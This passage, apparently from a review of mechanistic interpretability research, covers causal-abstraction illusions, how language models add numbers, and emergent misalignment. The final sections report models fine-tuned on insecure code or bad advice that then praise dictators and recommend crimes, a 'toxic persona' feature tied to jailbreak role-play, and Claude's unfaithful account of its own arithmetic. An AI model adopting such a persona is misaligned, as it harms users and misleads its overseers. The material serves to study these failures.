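Under the second condition, the map can compute the input from the activations, and then the value of any variable in the algorithm. Under the third, it can output activations after a swap that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only needs to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer. These conditions are plausible for real networks, though some may fail in particular cases.

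The proof does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained some. Their flexible maps were invertible neural networks. For indirect object identification, they proposed an algorithm with one variable, which recorded whether the second mention of the two names kept or reversed their original order. The flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

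Not every algorithm fitted in practice. The researchers also trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items have the same relation, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One proposed algorithm began by copying the first item, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers suspect their maps were not flexible enough.

One defence is to test the map on unfamiliar material. The flexible maps for indirect object identification scored poorly when the training and test prompts had no names in common. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should work whichever names are used, so passing this kind of test is much better evidence of such a variable than passing on new prompts with familiar names.

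The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. With a linear map, the IIA for a 410-million-weight Pythia model rose roughly as the model learned the task, as expected if the map reflects something the model does. With a flexible map, the IIA was nearly 100% throughout. But the IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that the linear result is more trustworthy.

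Restricting the search to linear maps also assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a search limited to linear maps could miss it and lead researchers to reject the right algorithm.

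### Dormant pathways

Even a rotation can give a misleading result, because a swap along one direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion.

Two numbers are enough to reproduce this misleading result. Suppose d is −1 or 1 depending on the input, and later layers ignore it. Suppose s is 0 on every ordinary input, but the output would change if s rose. If the base input has d = −1 and the source input has d = 1, then (d, s) is (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. The diagonal is the direction in which d and s rise equally. Replacing only the base's component along the diagonal with the source's adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 1). The output changes because s has risen, but it looks as if the output depended on d.

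Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues report it, is that researchers can still use an explanation found with DAS to predict and control the model's outputs. Another is that a direction can be correct even if later layers do not use part of it. For example, if earlier layers write a variable equally to two units and later layers read only one of them, the diagonal across both units still correctly describes where the variable is.

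Both sides have a point, but we can check how their examples differ. In the reply's example, the unit that later layers read changes with the variable on ordinary inputs, whereas in the illusion s never changes until someone intervenes. The illusion is therefore a false explanation of the steps the network normally takes, even though it is a reliable way to control the output. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states its goal. Stating the goal settles whether the method is useful, but identifying the learned algorithm still requires finding out which case applies.

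### Features that borrow another feature's effect

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) generalised the problem in *Parasite Features*. They call a feature parasitic if it combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike a dormant pathway, the steering direction may be in use all the time for something else.

For example, suppose a language model stores a subject's gender as g (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its grammatical number as n (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and that only n affects the verb. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). A linear map lets us describe the same states by u = g and v = n − g, so "the man" has u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace u with the woman's value of 1 and keep v at 0, n becomes u + v = 1, and the model outputs "are". The swap makes it look as if gender determines whether the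 verb is plural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues built this absurd rule into an algorithm and found a map that made a Pythia model appear to follow it. Their maps rotated the activations, then applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but could not align the rule consistently. However, they proved that under stricter conditions, rotations can find parasite features.

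They then tested a more plausible algorithm for how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. In this algorithm, a variable records whether to carry the one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked with the new maps, but had failed with rotations.

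But removing the two dimensions the map had found barely lowered the model's accuracy on addition, from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also connect the carry signal to changes in the answer other than ten, although carrying never produces such changes. As they note, other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, and the model may still represent the carry non-linearly. Their result is a strong reason to doubt this particular match between algorithm and model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model carries at all.

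They also suggest checking where ordinary inputs lie along the direction that steers the output. When they aligned a rule that the Pythia model does follow, that verbs agree in number with their subjects, ordinary prompts already lay on the side that matched their output. With the parasitic rules, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. A high IIA does not reveal this difference.

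### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many explanations fit each network, comparing one explanation of each is a poor way to tell whether two networks work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare networks without explaining either. They treat two explanations as equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks. By this standard, the two XOR formulas with reversed labels are equivalent.

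Their method, Congruity, first makes variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, on the assumption that this leaves the algorithm unchanged. It then measures how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's. Each comparison scores 1 if a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network, and 0 otherwise. After n rounds of two comparisons each, with a total score of s, the result is

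congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If it is closer only half the time, s is n and the congruity is 1, because the activations provide no evidence that the two networks work differently.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it may also measure how similar two methods are.

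On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit for the task while GPT-2 small and medium share another. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

In two unexplained exceptions, a Pythia model resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected. Models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The test with handwritten methods partly addresses this concern, because its variants had different designs. A harder problem is that Congruity requires identifying which parts of a network lie outside the circuit. If the circuit is misidentified, the altered network may no longer use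 the same algorithm.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some explanations are compatible because they differ only in detail, as the Clock and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem do. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing only explanations of the same type for the same behaviour, so their rival explanations disagree about which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is.

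They suggest that even this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but that it does matter if an explanation is meant to provide understanding. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Interpretability may have similar cases that no experiment could decide.

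The comparison with mechanics is only partly reassuring. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas rival explanations of a network are usually known to agree only on the swaps that someone has tried. Rival explanations can also have different practical consequences. If either of two units could hold the variable "at least one input is 1", and an engineer edits only one of them, the network may keep using the other.

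Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they see no good reason to dismiss an algorithm because it needs one more unit than another. They see more promise in criteria that account for all of a network's states and justify any omissions, and in combining several kinds of test.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, because several explanations of its role may predict the same effect. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region stops normal singing at once, yet birds recover after permanent damage to it. The immediate effect came partly from disrupting other regions, so on its own it would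 have given a false idea of what the silenced region does. The paper also recommends looking for what stays the same across networks trained from different seeds, since the networks may share an algorithm even when different units carry it out.

Requiring a unique explanation is probably too strict for most purposes. It is enough that all the remaining explanations imply the same answer to the question being asked. The six sets of cut-offs for the XOR circuit all imply the same outputs on the network's four inputs, but they differ on what a particular middle unit computes.

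## How language models add numbers

General-purpose language models learn to add even though nobody trains them only to add. As with modular addition, researchers can test every pair of numbers, at least up to two digits. In 2024 and 2025, three research groups published different descriptions of how language models add: a large collection of rules of thumb, a trigonometric method, and parallel calculations of the rough total and the last digit.

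### Sparse features and attribution graphs

The last of these descriptions relies on tools that translate activations into features. Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up its activations. It is a small extra network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature values f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

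f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b)

x̂ = W_dec·f

Training reduces the gap between x and x̂ while keeping f sparse (mostly zero). Some autoencoders do this by penalising the size of f, and others, called TopK, keep only the k largest values. In the earlier example of superposition, an autoencoder with three feature values could learn the directions of A, B and C and give each feature its own value.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes the next activations from them. A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes it as a wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to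 the predicted MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

Replacing all the MLP layers with these predictions gives a replacement model. This model is only approximate, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt that adds the error back, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains. If an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, an error term adds the other 2. They also fix the attention at its values on that prompt. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original only because they built it to, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same steps.

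An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model influence one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the error terms, the possible outputs and the prompt's tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the value of s and w(s→t) is the weight between them. If s has a value of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1 to the input of t. A graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

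### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) directly studied neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. The models added, subtracted, multiplied and divided numbers that each fit in one token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the model then raise the logit of the right answer.

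In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to do the arithmetic. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. For instance, one neuron active on 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single neuron picks out 158, but many raise its logit slightly, and it ends up with the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

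They wrote a program that gives a neuron a label, such as "result between 150 and 180", if the questions that activate it most strongly overlap enough with those the label describes. It found a label for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. Setting all the neurons with one label to zero lowered accuracy on the matching questions by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other questions. The loss was only partial, presumably because several types of heuristic support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose labels matched the question brought accuracy close to zero.

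Nikankin and colleagues also report that their circuit of attention heads and MLP layers accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the measure behind this figure is lenient. It takes the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit (NL) and rescales it:

faithfulness = (NL with only the circuit − NL with nothing) / (1 − NL with nothing)

If NL is 0.5 when everything is ablated and 0.98 when only the circuit is intact, faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.96. But an NL of 0.98 means another answer has a higher logit, so the circuit gets the question wrong. The ablations of labelled neurons are better evidence because they measure accuracy.

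The heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually, and removing them severely damaged the model's arithmetic even at the earliest stage of training when it could do arithmetic well. There was no sign of the switch from one method to another that happens in grokking.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They first looked at how the models represent numbers, and found that the activations for a number a are close to a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360°·a/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle that repeats every T numbers, and the linear term a stretches the circle into a helix.

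They propose that the models add by adding angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The table works through 36 + 59.

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

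As in modular addition, using several circles helps to separate the right answer from wrong ones. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, but 36° apart on the circle of period 10. Adding with the line alone is unreliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but for sums up to 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

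"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing a number's activations with values from the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result cannot be explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

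In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for the input to each of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, using the same periods as the helices. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and set all other neurons to their average values, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. This is a stricter test than labelling neurons, because the model has to produce its answers using the formulas.

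The evidence for the Clock itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but the Pizza algorithm produces an angle for the answer without them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b also had less influence on the answer than in the other two models, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

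GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix explanation well. When it gave a wrong number, that number was exactly 10 too low or too high 74% of the time. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 cannot distinguish 85 from 95, so a model that relied heavily on them would make this kind of mistake. Failing to carry a one would also make an answer 10 too low, but questions that require carrying were not significantly more common among these errors.

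### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Their graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate total:

1. Features for the two inputs represent both their last digits (6 and 9) and their approximate sizes.
2. The last digits activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
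3. The sizes activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
4. Together these favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model needs no separate carrying step, because the estimate of 92 already takes both whole numbers into account. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 89 would favour 85 instead.

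The features in the middle of each path act like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like them. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature read both numbers directly and was active for every sum equal to 5. Let h(a, b) be the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold. Because h just adds a contribution from a to one from b,

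h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Recognising all the pairs with a given sum, and no others, therefore takes at least one intermediate step.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of features in the original model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the model calculates the two parts separately. However, reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic (6 + 6 ends in 2). Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

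The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature to add numbers in general, not only to answer one form of question.

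### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it does not match the graph. The researchers checked that the same features were involved when the sum was part of this longer conversation.

They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the model's internal steps to improve its answers, while the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written. Nothing in this process requires the two to agree. One sum in one model is little evidence of how often self-descriptions are wrong, but it shows that a model can give a fluent, arithmetically correct explanation that poorly describes the algorithm it used.

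### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts come from partly different models and rely on different kinds of evidence.

| Account | Models | Main evidence | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Labelling neurons and removing them by label | Labels fit 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Replacing activations with formulas | Formulas give about 75% of the performance of the important neurons in GPT-J |
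| Rough size and last digit (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graph, and changing features | One sum in detail, with a transcoder whose average error is 21.7% |

The percentages cannot be compared because they measure different things (a share of neurons, a share of performance and an error in predicting activations). The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement, since the first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

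Much of the remaining difference between these accounts is in how they describe the mechanism. For example, Nikankin and colleagues would label a neuron a heuristic if it is active when a sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the same neuron as a wave of period 10 with a threshold, because cos(36°·(a + b − 5)) equals 1 for exactly those sums and at most 0.81 for all others. Similarly, Claude's last-digit path does much the same job as the circle of period 10, and its rough path does the job of the line and the circle of period 100.

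Ameisen and colleagues similarly say their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and they see the helix as a complementary account that starts from representations instead of computational steps. However, they found some important features that waves do not describe, such as one for numbers that start with 9, so the helix is probably an incomplete description of what Claude represents.

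The accounts differ on how organised the calculation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics, although they note that some neurons prepare information for later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. In Claude, simple features feed into lookup features, which feed into features for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues call this a graph of heuristics rather than a bag. The evidence for distinct stages is fairly strong, so "unordered" is the part of Nikankin and colleagues' account that most needs revision.

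These findings do not show which rule the models follow on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only sums of numbers below 100, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. The heuristics study used only numbers that each fit in one token. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, need a further method to combine the digits.

### What the replacement model leaves out

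The account of Claude also depends on how closely the transcoder reproduces the model's computation. The transcoder's average error is 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% that Ameisen and colleagues achieved on a smaller model with 18 layers. Even for the smaller model, the full replacement without error terms predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original predicted the correct token, but with a probability below 80%.

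Error terms restore the right output but explain nothing, because the graph does not show where they come from. In one case, Claude refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malware, and almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. The graph also leaves out why attention moves information from one place to another. This omission matters little for addition, where attention mostly copies the numbers, but it can hide how the model chose its answer to a multiple-choice question. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

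A transcoder can also predict a layer's output accurately while using different steps from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged over further layers. Cross-layer transcoders may be especially likely to leave out steps. On one prompt about capital cities, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven steps between features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

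*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model that computes a known logical function. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same result, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. The work was a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary. Still, the result is a reason to be more confident that Claude's two paths exist than that each has the number of steps shown in the graph.

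Researchers can also mislabel features. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check because the researchers could plot each feature's value on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be much harder to notice in a feature for something like refusing a request.

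### Features that change with the seed

If sparse autoencoders found a model's true features, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched the features of one autoencoder one-to-one with those of the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both, meaning the paired directions were within about 45° of each other.

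By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features falls only slowly as more runs are added. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

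The features that only one autoencoder found were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

How much the seed matters depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds, but they used smaller autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders than with TopK ones. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Training two autoencoders together and forcing them to learn similar features may also help. A 2024 study by Marks and colleagues found that this could improve TopK autoencoders.

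Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Two different lists can both be accurate, just as the difference network's first matrix had two equally good decompositions. A feature's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, which makes it harder to confirm that a model has no feature for deception.

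These figures do not apply directly to Claude's addition features, which come from a cross-layer transcoder. Training that transcoder with a different seed might still have split the calculation into different features. The broad account is less vulnerable to this problem, because Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in the neurons of other models without training an autoencoder or transcoder.

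## Which lesson a fine-tuned language model has learned

Fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice could teach it to give bad medical advice or to be harmful in general. Both rules fit the training examples, just as the linear and hierarchical rules fit the same English questions, but they produce very different answers on other topics. Unlike the rules for addition or grammar, these rules are dispositions, and people may not notice which one the model has learned until someone asks it about another subject.

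### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can learn the general rule. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against human values or intentions.

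How often the model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how the answers are scored. Another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and again for coherence. In the original scheme, an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50, which excludes gibberish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge or cut-off is applied to the same answers.

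As a control in the original experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced little of the broad misalignment. The code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and the reason the request implied for the flaws seemed to matter.

This difference does not always reappear in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on both versions. The insecure-code runs gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course runs 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf did find the expected difference with a finer measurement, which calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of harmful answers relative to harmless ones. The effect was larger for the insecure version, but only by about 7%, and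 a first step on ordinary, harmless chat raised the relative probability of harmful answers at least as much.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. The bad answers in the earlier experiments came from another language model and might have carried subtle traces of its instructions to be bad. A score contains far less information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training was reaching a general trait the model could already represent.

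### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models learn the general lesson when the narrow one would do. They published their answer in a 2025 forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and a 2026 conference paper. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise its advantage as efficiency and stability. An efficient solution, in the sense used to explain grokking, gets a low loss from small weights, and a stable one keeps its low loss when the weights change slightly.

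A toy calculation shows how a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose a model has two weights, g and m. The harmfulness of its medical answers is 3g + m, and the harmfulness of its answers on other topics is 3g. Changing g therefore affects medical answers three times as much as changing m by the same amount, as might happen if the model already had a well-developed representation of a harmful speaker. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice pushes 3g + m towards 1.

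| Solution | g | m | Harmfulness on medical questions | Harmfulness on other topics | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reached by gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent changes g three times as fast as m, so it ends at a solution that is nearly as harmful on other topics as on medicine. Weight decay would favour this solution too. We could force the narrow solution by adding good answers on other topics to the training data, which would push g back to zero. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) lists the work of Turner, Soligo and colleagues among methods that use additional data to make a model learn one trait without another.

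Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without adding data. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns. No run fitted the advice as well as the others while being clearly better aligned on other topics, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers. This fits the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach. But all the runs used the same starting model and data, so the search covered only a small part of the possibilities.

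### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for whatever plays the part of g. They used model diffing, which compares a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the model, then took the following steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
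2. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
3. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and read the texts that activated them.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models give fewer of them. The rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the paper's main comparison.

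They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. But it also changes what the model says about money, politics and human beings.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering individual features raised the share of misaligned answers from aligned models to as much as 62%, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

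Steering in both directions is good evidence that these features can control misalignment, but it does not show that the toxic persona is what fine-tuning changed. Wang and colleagues chose their ten features partly because steering with them worked. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the features produce the behaviour may require studying circuits.

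Nadaf's experiments address part of this gap, because they identify the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. The model read each response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described them as careful. Since the response was identical both times, any difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, lay largely in the same few directions.

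Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the non-random directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this model needed them to learn from the bad data at all. The experiment therefore does not separate the general lesson from the narrow one.

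Another of Nadaf's results is more useful for that purpose. Broad misalignment might be a side effect of optimisation, in which changes that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Or the model might in effect treat the bad examples as evidence about what kind of speaker it is imitating. If so, the same number of bad examples should be stronger evidence, and cause more broad misalignment, when they come from several subjects, since a speaker who is reckless about medicine, money and sport is probably reckless in general. Spreading a fixed number over four subjects increased broad misalignment by more than Nadaf's controls for combining subjects could explain. This favours the second explanation, though only for one model of one size.

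### Whether there is one general trait

If every bad data set strengthened the same trait, models trained on different data should change internally in the same way. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models largely do. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers, and called the difference a misalignment direction. Directions from models trained on different data were very similar, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from another made that other model more aligned.

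Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that the data sets behind this result all consisted of requests for advice. They extended the comparison to other kinds of data, including a set of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this set also causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote data as programming tasks without changing what it said.

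| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tuned models | Average cosine similarity of their misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

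An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.3%. So the direction that Soligo and colleagues found is shared only among some data sets. Converting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

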